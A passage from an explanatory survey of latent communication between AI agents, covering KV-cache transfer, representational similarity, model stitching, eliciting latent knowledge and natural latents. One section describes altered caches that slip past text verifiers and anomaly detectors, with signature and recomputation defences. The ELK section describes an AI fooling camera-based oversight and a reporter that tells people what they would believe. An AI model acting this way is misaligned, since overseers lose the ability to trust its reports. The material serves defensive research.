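The researchers tried six sender-receiver pairings of Qwen3 models on six benchmarks. When only the sender saw the question, the converted cache beat both text and Cache-to-Cache in 33 of the 36 combinations. Receivers solved 82% to 91% of the grade-school maths problems from the cache alone, compared with 19% to 57% from text. That gap is partly due to weak messages, because the sender wrote the text itself and could have given the receiver the full question by copying it word for word. When both models saw the question, the cache won on all three benchmarks used to train the adapter. Text won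 on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and in five of six comparisons on medical questions.

In a third test, two agents each read a document before anyone had asked a question, and a third agent then answered from both. With an 8B model sending to a 4B model, 56.0% of answers were exactly right when the receiver used caches, compared with 23.8% when it was forwarded the complete documents as text and 35.9% when it read every document directly. Chen and colleagues take this to show that the form of the evidence matters as well as its availability. But they had trained the adapter for this task, while the receiver reading documents had no adapter, so training could account for much of the difference. Each new pair of models also needs a new adapter.

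### More bytes without more facts

Qwen3-4B's published configuration gives it 36 layers, with 8 groups of keys and values in each. Every key and every value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number usually takes two bytes. The cache for one token therefore takes

36 layers × 8 groups × 2 (key and value) × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

A token of text is one choice from a vocabulary of about 152,000, which takes log₂ 152,000, or about 17 bits.

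| What is sent | Size with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| One token of text | About 17 bits, or 2 bytes |
| One activation | 2,560 numbers, or 5,120 bytes |
| KV cache for one token | 147,456 bytes |
| A message of 80 tokens as text | About 170 bytes |
| KV cache for those 80 tokens | 11.8 million bytes |

A thousand tokens of text hold at most about 2 kilobytes of information, while Qwen3-4B's cache for them takes up 147 megabytes, about 70,000 times as much. A model computes its cache from what it reads, using fixed weights, so the cache can't give the washer any information about the house that wasn't in the finder's input or weights. Anyone with the same text and weights could compute the cache again, and most of its bytes save the receiver from having to do so.

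Similarly, a theorem in the LatentMAS paper shows that an agent gives equivalent outputs whether it receives its predecessor's cache or takes in the predecessor's outputs directly. Zou and colleagues call this lossless transfer, but it also means that transferring the cache adds nothing beyond what the agent would get from those outputs.

An internal state can still contain more than the message a sender would have written. Liu notes that an activation can encode several possible next words with their probabilities, and that choosing one word discards the others. If the finder's model assigns the highest probability to "drawer" but a fair chance to "shelf", sending only "drawer" leaves out the second possibility. A longer message could have mentioned both, so the information is lost because the message is short, not because it is text.

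The receiving model also has to be able to use the states it is sent. Zou and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions, it could take 377 tokens of text to express one latent step of Qwen3-8B. At that rate, 40 steps would hold as much information as about 15,000 tokens, yet the measured gain over text was a point or two. On three tasks with a larger model, accuracy peaked at 40 to 80 steps and then levelled off or fell. Liu adds that a large cache can even do harm if its positions or layers do not line up with the receiver's.

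Size also affects speed. Liu gives a condition for when sending a state is faster than sending text:

*t*saved > *t*setup + *S*/*B* + *t*align + *t*inject

The left side is the time saved on writing and reading text. The right side contains the time to set up the transfer, the size of the state *S* divided by the bandwidth *B*, and the times to convert and insert the state. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) estimates that agents in an experiment on one machine took 3.0 seconds per task with text and 2.4 with caches, which averaged 279 megabytes. On separate machines, those agents would have needed a link carrying about 440 megabytes a second to break even, more than four times what many home networks carry.

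### What a check of the text misses

Liu recommends sending a short readable statement along with the internal state in systems that people have to audit. Brito and Baquero built a system that does this. Several specialists each hold part of the evidence for a question, write a short statement, and pass their KV caches to a coordinator, which gives the final answer. A verifier reads the statements and can exclude a specialist, but it doesn't examine the caches.

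They ran the system with Qwen3-4B on 65 HiddenBench tasks and counted answers that matched the correct one exactly:

| What the answering model received | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| The specialists' statements | 15 of 65 (0.231) |
| All the evidence as text, in one prompt | 18 of 65 (0.277) |
| The specialists' caches, with no verifier | 22 of 65 (0.338) |

The seven-answer gap between caches and statements could be chance (*p* = 0.14). The same comparison on 7,405 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one document, gave 0.450 for caches and 0.244 for statements, so the advantage is probably real. However, the statements were short, and the caches covered all the evidence.

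Brito and Baquero then had one specialist in each task pass on an altered cache. Some alterations reduced the coordinator's score to zero or nearly zero. Checking the statements did not reveal these alterations, because a statement can stay plausible however the cache is altered.

Checking the numbers in the cache helped only a little. A filter that rejected caches with unusually large or small values caught crude alterations. Alterations designed to stay within the normal range got past it and cut the share of exact matches from 0.323 to 0.077. When the attacker took a trained detector into account, the detector did no better than excluding specialists at random. It is also hard to distinguish honest caches from altered ones by how unusual they look, since an honest specialist may stand out because it has seen evidence that the others lack.

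### What a signature can show

Brito and Baquero had more success with a signed manifest, a short record sent with the cache. It lists the specialist, the session, the model, the written statement, the shape of the cache and a digest (a short code that changes if any part of the cache changes). The sender signs the record with a secret key, and the coordinator checks the signature before using the cache. In a replay of recorded runs, the check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. A correct cryptographic check should get a perfect score, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. *KVMARK* (2026) instead puts a fragile watermark in the cache.

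A signature shows that nobody changed the cache after the sender signed it, but not that the sender's state is true. If the finder's state wrongly places a kettle in the hall, the finder will sign a cache containing that error, and the washer will receive it intact. Errors will pass through in the same way if someone tampers with a specialist before it signs. Brito and Baquero state this limit. The manifest also ties the statement to the cache without testing whether they agree.

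An auditor with the sender's weights and complete input could recompute the cache and compare it with the one sent. A mismatch larger than rounding error would show that the cache didn't come from that input, even if the sender had signed it. Recomputing takes as much work as the sender's original computation, so it would suit spot checks better than routine use.

The auditor would need the complete input, not just the words that the cache covers, because the cache for those words can also carry information from earlier text. In a preliminary experiment, Fu and colleagues gave a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the cache for the examples. The model answered 62.3% of questions correctly from the remaining cache, compared with 58.4% when it was never given the examples.

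### Turning latent messages into text

Recomputing a cache shows where it came from, but a person still can't read it. Zou and colleagues include a "debug mode" in LatentMAS that converts latent steps into readable text. In principle this is easy, because the matrix *W*out can turn the activation from any latent step into a probability for each token. But if one step gives "drawer" 0.40, "shelf" 0.35 and "sink" 0.25, a readout of the most likely word shows only "drawer", while the next agent receives all three possibilities. On 300 medical questions, the activations from latent steps fell in roughly the same region of the model's internal space as those for words written by text-based agents. This suggests that latent steps cover similar subject matter to written reasoning, but it doesn't show what any one step means.

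Ramesh and Li propose translating an activation according to the beliefs it produces in a listener, but leave this for future work. An auditor could insert the finder's activation into a spare copy of the washer's model, ask where the cup is, and record the answer. Chen and colleagues' receivers answered questions from caches alone, which suggests that this can work. The method covers only the questions the auditor thinks to ask, and it shows only how the washer would interpret the message. If the washer's model misreads the finder's state, the translation will contain the same mistake. This makes it harder to learn what the finder believes, but does not interfere with predicting what the washer will do. A later section describes models trained to read activations.

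An auditor can also find out whose cache mattered without reading any of the caches. Brito and Baquero reran each task with different subsets of the specialists. Of the 21 tasks that the coordinator got right from caches in this test, 10 had at least one specialist whose removal made the answer wrong. In those tasks, an auditor would know which specialist's evidence to examine first.

Brito and Baquero review earlier studies that recovered private content from activations and similar internal states. Fu and colleagues had suggested that sending caches could improve privacy because the models exchange no explicit text. If outsiders can reconstruct text from the caches, that benefit is doubtful, but auditors could use the same techniques to recover what a sender had read.

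## Whether separately trained models represent the world alike

If two companies built the finder and the washer around different language models, neither robot could use the other's activations directly, but the models could still represent the world in the same way. For example, both might represent cups as more similar to plates than to sofas. An engineer might then be able to convert one model's activations into the other's. To test whether two models share this structure, researchers give them the same inputs and compare which inputs each model represents as similar. They call the result *representational similarity*.

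### Two measures of similarity

The simpler measure is *mutual nearest neighbours* (mKNN). For each of *n* items, the researcher lists the *k* items closest to it in each model and counts how many appear on both lists:

mKNN = average over items *i* of |*N*₁(*i*) ∩ *N*₂(*i*)| / *k*

Here *N*₁(*i*) and *N*₂(*i*) are the two lists for item *i*. Suppose there are five items, *k* is 2, and each model's activation for an item is a single number.

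| Item | Model 1 | Model 2 | Two nearest in model 1 | Two nearest in model 2 | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0 | 1 | Plate, kettle | Plate, kettle | 2 |
| Plate | 1 | 0 | Cup, kettle | Cup, kettle | 2 |
| Kettle | 3 | 4 | Plate, cup | Lamp, cup | 1 |
| Lamp | 8 | 6 | Sofa, kettle | Kettle, cup | 1 |
| Sofa | 10 | 12 | Lamp, kettle | Lamp, kettle | 2 |

The models share 8 of 10 neighbours, so mKNN is 0.8, but two unrelated models would average *k*/(*n* − 1) by chance, which is 0.5 here. With 1,024 items and ten neighbours each, the chance level is only about 0.01.

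*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) also depends on distances. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average activation from every item's activation and takes the dot product of the results for each pair of items. This gives one table of similarities per model, *K*₁ and *K*₂, and

CKA = ⟨*K*₁, *K*₂⟩ / (‖*K*₁‖ ‖*K*₂‖)

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. The denominator removes the effect of each table's overall scale. CKA is 1 if the tables are the same apart from scale, and rotating either model's space does not change CKA.

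In the example, CKA is 0.88. If model 2 put the sofa at 100 instead of 12, every item would keep its two nearest neighbours, so mKNN would stay at 0.8, but CKA would fall to 0.56. Researchers call mKNN a local measure and CKA a global one, because CKA depends on the distances between all the items.

### Stitching tests use

Even if two models arrange items alike, one may be unable to work from the other's states. *Model stitching* tests whether it can:

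1. The experimenter keeps the early layers of model 1 and the late layers of model 2.
2. A small adapter converts the output of the first part into input for the second.
3. Training adjusts only the adapter and leaves both models' weights fixed.
4. The experimenter measures how well the combined model does the task.

If the combined model does well, the early layers of model 1 produce the information that the late layers of model 2 need, in a form the adapter can convert. The adapter has to be small, because a large one could do part of the task itself. The trained cache adapters in the previous section convert states in much the same way, though some are large.

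### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

They argue that photographs and sentences are both traces of the same events. Consider an idealised network that learns which observations tend to occur together. The similarity it assigns to two observations *x* and *y* approaches

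log [ *P*(*x*, *y*) / (*P*(*x*) *P*(*y*)) ] + a constant

If cups and saucers occur together ten times as often as chance would predict, the first term is log 10 both for a network trained on photographs and for one trained on text. Both networks should therefore end up with the same table of similarities. Huh and colleagues add that fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks, that larger networks are more likely to find a good one, and that training favours simple solutions.

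The derivation assumes that each kind of observation preserves everything about the event. A caption such as "a cup in a drawer" leaves out the cup's colour and most other details a photograph would show, so real networks will probably agree only in part.

Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at language, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models, but the highest mKNN score was only about 0.16. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out that Huh and colleagues found only "a very weak trend" when they used CKA.

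### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. One cause is width, the number of values in an activation. In a very wide space, unrelated items all lie about equally far apart, so two wide models have similar tables of distances even if the researcher has paired the items at random. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 layers each offer 900 pairs of layers, and the best of 900 chance scores is usually higher than the best of the 100 from two 10-layer models.

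Their correction measures what chance alone would produce:

1. Shuffle the items of one model, so that a picture of a cup may go with a caption about a sofa.
2. Compute the similarity for all pairs of layers again and keep the best match.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Replace the original score *s* with (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or with zero if *s* is below τ.

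Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only short distances showed no agreement after the correction. Vision models and more capable language models therefore matched more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

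Bangachev and colleagues suggest why models might agree on which objects are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In their account, an activation is roughly a sum of directions for an object's attributes, such as "holds liquid" or "breakable". Objects that share many attributes are neighbours in any good model, but models weight the attributes differently, which changes the distances. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones, as would be expected if more examples made each model's estimates less noisy. Even where models agree, people might not recognise the attributes.

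### Untrained models and shared reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that trained language models were less alike than untrained ones. If models became alike by learning about the same world, the trained ones should have been more alike. The study gave 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 models and compared all 91 pairs. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 for the trained models and 0.864 for copies with random weights. Neighbour overlap was 0.435 for the trained models and 0.592 for the copies. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the design that all these models share, and that training makes them less alike.

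A smaller study supports the result for CKA but not for neighbours. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5, a model of a different design. In the middle layers, CKA fell from about 0.81 without training to 0.01 with it, while mKNN rose from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. He attributes the low CKA after training to a few positions in the activation with very large values, which outweigh the rest. The comparison covers only one pair of models and a few dozen words, so it does not overturn the larger study, but it suggests that CKA between raw activations is a poor guide to what models have learned.

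Usama and Chang also asked whether models that represent a problem alike reason about it alike:

| Comparison | CKA |
|---|---|
| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 |
| Problems that at least 10 of the 14 solved | 0.830 |
| Layers before the correctness of the answer can be read from the activations | 0.875 |
| Layers after that point | 0.274 |

The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong, except in maths, where the pattern was reversed. They were far more alike while taking in a problem than while producing an answer. These CKA values lack the kind of correction that Gröger and colleagues propose. The paper's main text also doesn't explain why the average for trained models is 0.612 in one comparison and above 0.8 in others.

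In another test, researchers trained a classifier to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to a second model. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the relevant directions changed 1.5% of answers on the few problems that every model had solved and 5.5% on a larger set. The models may share a little information about whether they are right, but it hardly affects their answers.

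Two robots could therefore have very similar representations of a kitchen and still draw different conclusions from them. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind to the Platonic hypothesis. If poor light makes a horse trigger the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone cannot settle whether that state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". Two models could also share this error, and their similarity score would not reveal it. Landau and Keren argue that what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

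### Whether the correction removes too much

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected that mKNN and CKA differ in two ways at once, because mKNN is local and measures which items are related, while CKA is global and measures distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* introduces a global measure that does not depend on exact distances. It links all the items in each model into one tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two models' trees share. After correction for chance, this overlap still grew with model capability. The trend weakened when the researchers also required the shared links to match in length, and it weakened in the same way when they required the distances between shared neighbours to match.

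In October, Shi, Han and colleagues replied to both studies in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026). They prove that such a tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, so tree overlap is mostly another measure of local agreement.

Their reply to Gröger and colleagues concerns the threshold τ. For one pair of layers, the average CKA after random shuffling is

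√(*d*₁ *d*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are roughly the numbers of directions in which each layer's activations vary. Suppose that a vision layer varies in 50 directions, and that the most varied layer of a small language model does so in 200. With 1,024 items, the chance level is about 0.10. If a larger language model has a layer that varies in 800 directions, it rises to about 0.20. Now suppose that the best match between layers rises from 0.30 for the small model to 0.35 for the large one. Using these chance levels as thresholds, the corrected scores are 0.20/0.90 = 0.22 and 0.15/0.80 = 0.19. The larger model had the higher score before the correction and has the lower one after it, even if its best match involves a different layer from the one that raised the threshold.

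Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The numbers below are rank correlations between CKA and model size, so 1 means larger models always had higher CKA.

| Language models | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |

After correction, the trend remained only in Pythia, the one family in which CKA grew faster than the chance level. When the researchers chose the layers in advance instead of searching for the best match, the direction of the corrected trend did not change in any of the four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

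Their results don't establish global convergence either. Contrary to their prediction, the LLaMA-1 trend also reversed when they corrected each pair of layers separately before choosing the best one, so the search across layers can't be the whole explanation. The trends are also fragile. Scaling the activations differently reversed the BLOOMZ trend at middle layers for both CKA and mKNN, and the OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 results are each based on three model sizes.

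Agreement about neighbours also depends on the number of items. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues found that mKNN collapses on large sets of images. In Shi and colleagues' own tests with ten neighbours, the typical score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. The score expected by chance fell faster, from about 0.039 to 0.0006, so the ratio of the typical score to chance rose from roughly 2 to 14. With more images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it. Two models may agree that a photograph shows a cup in a kitchen and still disagree about which of a hundred similar photographs it most resembles.

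### Models that predict the effects of actions

Most of this evidence comes from models that classify images or continue text, but a robot also has to predict what its actions will do. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, August 2026) tests networks trained to make such predictions. A fixed vision model turns each scene into the numbers that the network works with. The researchers trained networks with different vision models in five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and pushing an object.

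The predictor that planned best served as the reference, and the others were compared by how many neighbours they shared with it. Over ten rounds of training, two predictors built on quite different vision models, SigLIP and MAE, generally came to share more neighbours with the reference, while one built on ResNet, an older kind of vision network, did not. Further training did not steadily increase the similarity.

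They then stitched predictors together, taking the first three layers from one and the last three from another. The table gives the share of planning tasks each combined model completed. On its own, the reference model, DINOv2, completed 100% of the maze tasks and 90% of a second set involving a wall. SigLIP completed 100% and 86%, and MAE completed 88% and 56%.

| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
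|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

In the maze, every combination kept most of its ability. In the wall task, the choice of model for the first half mattered a great deal, and Li and colleagues suggest that MAE's early layers lacked information that the later layers needed. An adapter can only convert information that is already there. The paper's "retention" score divides the combined model's success rate by the product of the two separate rates, which makes the results look better than they are. For example, SigLIP followed by MAE scores 1.04 in the wall task, although it did worse than either model alone.

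### Transplanting a state into another language model

Language models from different companies are a harder case. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a network to convert one model's activations into another's and tested it on 20 new questions. In three pairings of Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, 45% to 50% of the converted activations were closer to the second model's own activation for the same question than to its activation for any of the other 19, compared with 5% by chance. Converting from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance.

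He then inserted converted activations into the second model while it completed the prompt "Answer:" and checked whether the text it wrote was closest to the original question. As a control, he inserted the activation for a different question.

| From | To | Right question's state | Wrong question's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |
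| Phi-3-mini | Mistral-7B | 0% | 3.3% |

The one success was 7 out of 30 trials, which used only ten questions between them. It was barely significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.047). AI agents also wrote the code, did the statistics and drafted the paper under the author's direction, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

Even the successful transplants usually carried over the topic but not the details. A question about the square of 9 led Phi-3 to write about the area of a triangle, and one about a bicycle's wheels led it to write about how many legs animals have. If the washer received the finder's state in this way, it might pick up the topic of cups or furniture but not which drawer to open.

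### Translating without a dictionary

The converters and adapters above learn from paired data, meaning both models' states for the same inputs. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues described *vec2vec*, which needs no pairs. It works on *embeddings*, single lists of numbers that search engines and databases use to represent whole texts. The researchers start with one collection of embeddings from model 1 and another from model 2, computed from different texts. They train a translator to meet several conditions:

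- A second network must be unable to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones of model 2.
- Translating an embedding to model 2 and back must return something close to the original.
- Texts that were similar before translation must stay similar after it.

In the best cases, a translated embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to model 2's own embedding of the same text, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. For some pairs of models, the translator also matched more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings to their counterparts without an error.

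With no pairs to learn from, the translator can use only the overall shape of each collection, so it could not succeed unless the shapes were alike. Its success is stronger evidence of shared structure than overlap between neighbours. But text-embedding models are trained in similar ways to place texts with similar meanings together. Two agents' activations in the middle of a task may correspond less closely.

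The method also creates a privacy risk. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from an unknown model into the space of a known one and recovered information about the original texts, for up to 80% of documents with some pairs of models. A company that stores only its robot's embeddings therefore can't assume they are unreadable to outsiders.

### What two agents could do with these results

The makers of the finder and the washer could compare their models without exchanging activations. Each company would run the same few hundred household objects through its own model and send the other a list of each object's nearest neighbours. If one model puts the kettle with the plates and the other puts it with the lamps, the robots may interpret "put away the kitchenware" differently. Even closely matching lists would not show that the robots agree about a particular cup on a given day.

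Translating embeddings from one model's space to another's is practical. If the finder stores its notes as embeddings, the washer could translate them into its own model's space and search them by topic, without needing paired examples from the finder's maker. An embedding of a whole note may not preserve which of two drawers the note mentioned, so the washer should fetch the original text before acting on it.

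To use the finder's states directly, the washer needs white-box access to its own model, the finder's activations, and a converter trained for that pair of models. Stitching worked between some predictors with the same overall design. Between language models, transplanting single activations mostly failed, but cache adapters have done better. Before relying on any of these converters, an engineer should test it on facts that only the sender has seen and that differ in one detail, such as whether a cup is in the top or bottom drawer.

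## Whether a machine's concepts can be put in human terms

The finder and the washer could use each other's models perfectly even if their owner could not understand either one. A converter between the models only has to turn one robot's activations into states the other can use. A translation for people has to express those activations in concepts people already have, such as "clean" or "in the drawer". It also has to be accurate when nobody can check it, since people need it most in those cases.

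### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The vault's machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so the system chooses the actions:

1. A neural network, the *predictor*, receives the latest camera footage and a possible series of actions. It predicts what the camera will show if the system takes those actions.
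2. The system tries many series of actions on the predictor.
3. Another model, trained on people's judgements, scores how good each predicted video looks.
4. The system carries out the series with the best score.

Some actions, such as swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera, would produce a reassuring video even though the diamond is gone. The predictor can't reliably forecast that video unless its computation takes the swap or tampering into account, but it outputs only the video, which shows a diamond. Extra cameras may not help for long, since the system could find a plan that fools all of them.

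If people could ask the predictor whether the diamond was still there and get an honest answer, they could reject such plans without understanding how they work. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting these answers *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK). The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

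### Two reporters with the same score

An engineer adds a *reporter*, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions in plain language. The engineer trains it on questions with known answers, using scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened. The engineer hopes the reporter will still answer honestly about scenes people can't follow.

Christiano and colleagues assume, to keep the example simple, that the person and the predictor each reason with a network of linked variables. One of the person's variables might be the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the thief's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. Training could produce either of two reporters:

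- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the point that holds the diamond and checks whether that point is inside the vault. It reports what the model knows.
- The *human simulator* takes the footage, the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. It reports that conclusion.

| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
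|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | It is there | "It is there" | "It is there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | It is gone | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief clumsily covers the camera and takes it | It is gone | "It is gone" | "It is gone" |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | It is there | "It is gone" | "It is there" |

People can't label the swap reliably, so the training set should include only scenes like those in the top three rows. Both reporters give the same answers in those scenes, so training doesn't favor the honest one.

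Labelling mistakes make this problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and miss a fake in ten of them. The direct translator's answers then disagree with ten labels and the human simulator's with none, so training favours the human simulator even if neither reporter intends to deceive.

### Labels from the person who planned the trick

One remedy is to collect labels from someone who knows more than an observer could. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool another person who is watching, and then labels the scene. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer, so training penalises it.

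But training could produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. That simulated person could recognise any trick a human operator could devise, so the reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator. It would fail later if the system attacked the camera through some effect in the camera's transistors that no human knows about.

Other AI systems might teach people about such effects before those people label anything. Christiano and colleagues reply that such teaching could take far more computation than training the predictor, because the predictor did not have to learn in a form that people can follow.

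### A penalty for complicated reporters

Another remedy is to penalize complexity as well as errors in training, so that if two reporters make the same number of errors, training favors the simpler one. A direct translator should be simpler than a human simulator because it only needs a model of how the predictor represents a few concepts, while a human simulator needs a model of how people reason about the whole scene, even to answer one question.

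The counterexample applies when the direct translator is more complex than the human simulator, because a preference for simpler reporters then selects the simulator. The simulator's complexity depends on the person's model of the world, which stays the same size, while the translator's depends on the predictor's model, which may be much larger. If the predictor represents solid objects, finding a diamond in its model is easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, each extra level can make the translation longer.

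Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this example is not very realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. They are more hopeful about penalising computation time, because a direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. They describe ways this could also fail, but could not rule out that it would work with well-chosen training questions.

They reject a remedy as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails. The counterexamples therefore don't show that ordinary training produces human simulators, and even the simplest method might produce an honest reporter. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that some remedy works even in the worst case.

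### When a concept is sure to translate

A direct translator can exist only if someone can compute the person's concept from the machine's variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee this. A *latent* is a quantity in an agent's model that the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be two observable parts of the world, such as the detailed states of two separate pockets of gas in a closed tank. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

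- **Mediation:** *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ). For an agent that knows Λ, observing one part gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** *H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≤ ε and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≤ ε. Here *H* is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after observing one part. If ε is zero, either part alone settles Λ.

Temperature roughly meets both conditions for the gas. A thermometer gives the same reading in either pocket, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one pocket is almost no help in predicting the motion in the other.

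Now suppose that Alice's latent Λ is natural and that Bob describes the same gas with a quite different latent *M*. Bob's latent needs to meet only the mediation condition. In the exact case, a short argument shows that *M* determines Λ:

1. By redundancy, Alice can compute Λ from either part, so Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).
2. Fix the value of *M*. By mediation, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are now independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are independent too.
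3. These two quantities are always equal. Quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither of them varies.
4. Fixing *M* therefore fixes Λ, so Λ is a function of *M*.

Alice can rely on this without knowing which latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents give her this guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of *X*₁ as his latent, since it trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's concept would then translate only if she could compute it from *X*₁ alone. The same reasoning applies to *X*₂, so her concept must meet the redundancy condition.

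If both agents' latents are natural, each latent determines the other, so they contain the same information even if the agents use different names and numbers for the concept.

### A coin flipped 1,000 times

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example where the conditions hold only approximately. Someone flips a biased coin in two batches of 1,000. Before the flips, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Suppose the finder describes the coin by its bias, while the washer notes only whether a batch came up mostly heads or mostly tails.

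The bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The washer's concept approximately meets the redundancy condition, because the two batches nearly always have the same majority. Seeing the second batch reduces the uncertainty about the first batch's majority from 1 bit to an average of 0.058 bits.

That figure is easy to check roughly. A thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03. The majority is in real doubt only for biases within 0.03 of one half, which are about 6% of the possible biases. Close to 1 bit of uncertainty remains in those cases, so the average over all possible biases is about 0.06 bits.

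In the approximate version of the theorem, the uncertainty left in a translation is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

The finder can therefore work out the washer's concept from its own, with little uncertainty. The washer can't do the reverse, because "mostly heads" fits a bias of 0.6 as well as one of 0.9. The washer's concept also fails the mediation condition, because "mostly heads" doesn't explain why, if one batch contains 900 heads, the other probably contains about 900 too.

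The amount of data matters. If each batch is replaced by a single flip, the two flips match only two times in three, and knowing one leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the other. *Natural Latents: The Math*, an earlier exposition, notes that two single flips have no good natural latent, because they contain too little data to identify the bias. More detail doesn't always help. The exact number of heads in all 2,000 flips fails both conditions, because neither batch reveals the total, and anyone who knows the total can use one batch to work out exactly how many heads are in the other.

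Even the bias does not fully meet the strict redundancy condition, because each batch gives only an estimate of it. Rounding the bias makes its value easier to determine from either batch, but discards detail that explains why the batches resemble each other. The earlier exposition used a looser condition, which requires only that the two batches give nearly the same information about the latent. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a latent meets the looser conditions, some latent approximately meets the strict ones. A correction in the online version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof, and whether the claim holds is still an open question.

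### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations. The error bounds allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for differences in these probabilities. The agents must also divide the observations into *X*₁ and *X*₂ in the same way, and each agent's latent must explain the whole connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂.

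Before the finder reports the cup, the two robots expect different things to be in the drawer, so the theorem doesn't apply to their beliefs about its contents. It could apply to their concepts of "cup" and "drawer" if they make the same general predictions about cups and drawers. An experimenter would still have to test whether a real network's internal states satisfy the mediation condition.

The theorem also establishes only that a translation exists. The function from Bob's latent to Alice's could be extremely complicated, and this same possibility is why the complexity penalty fails in the vault example. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

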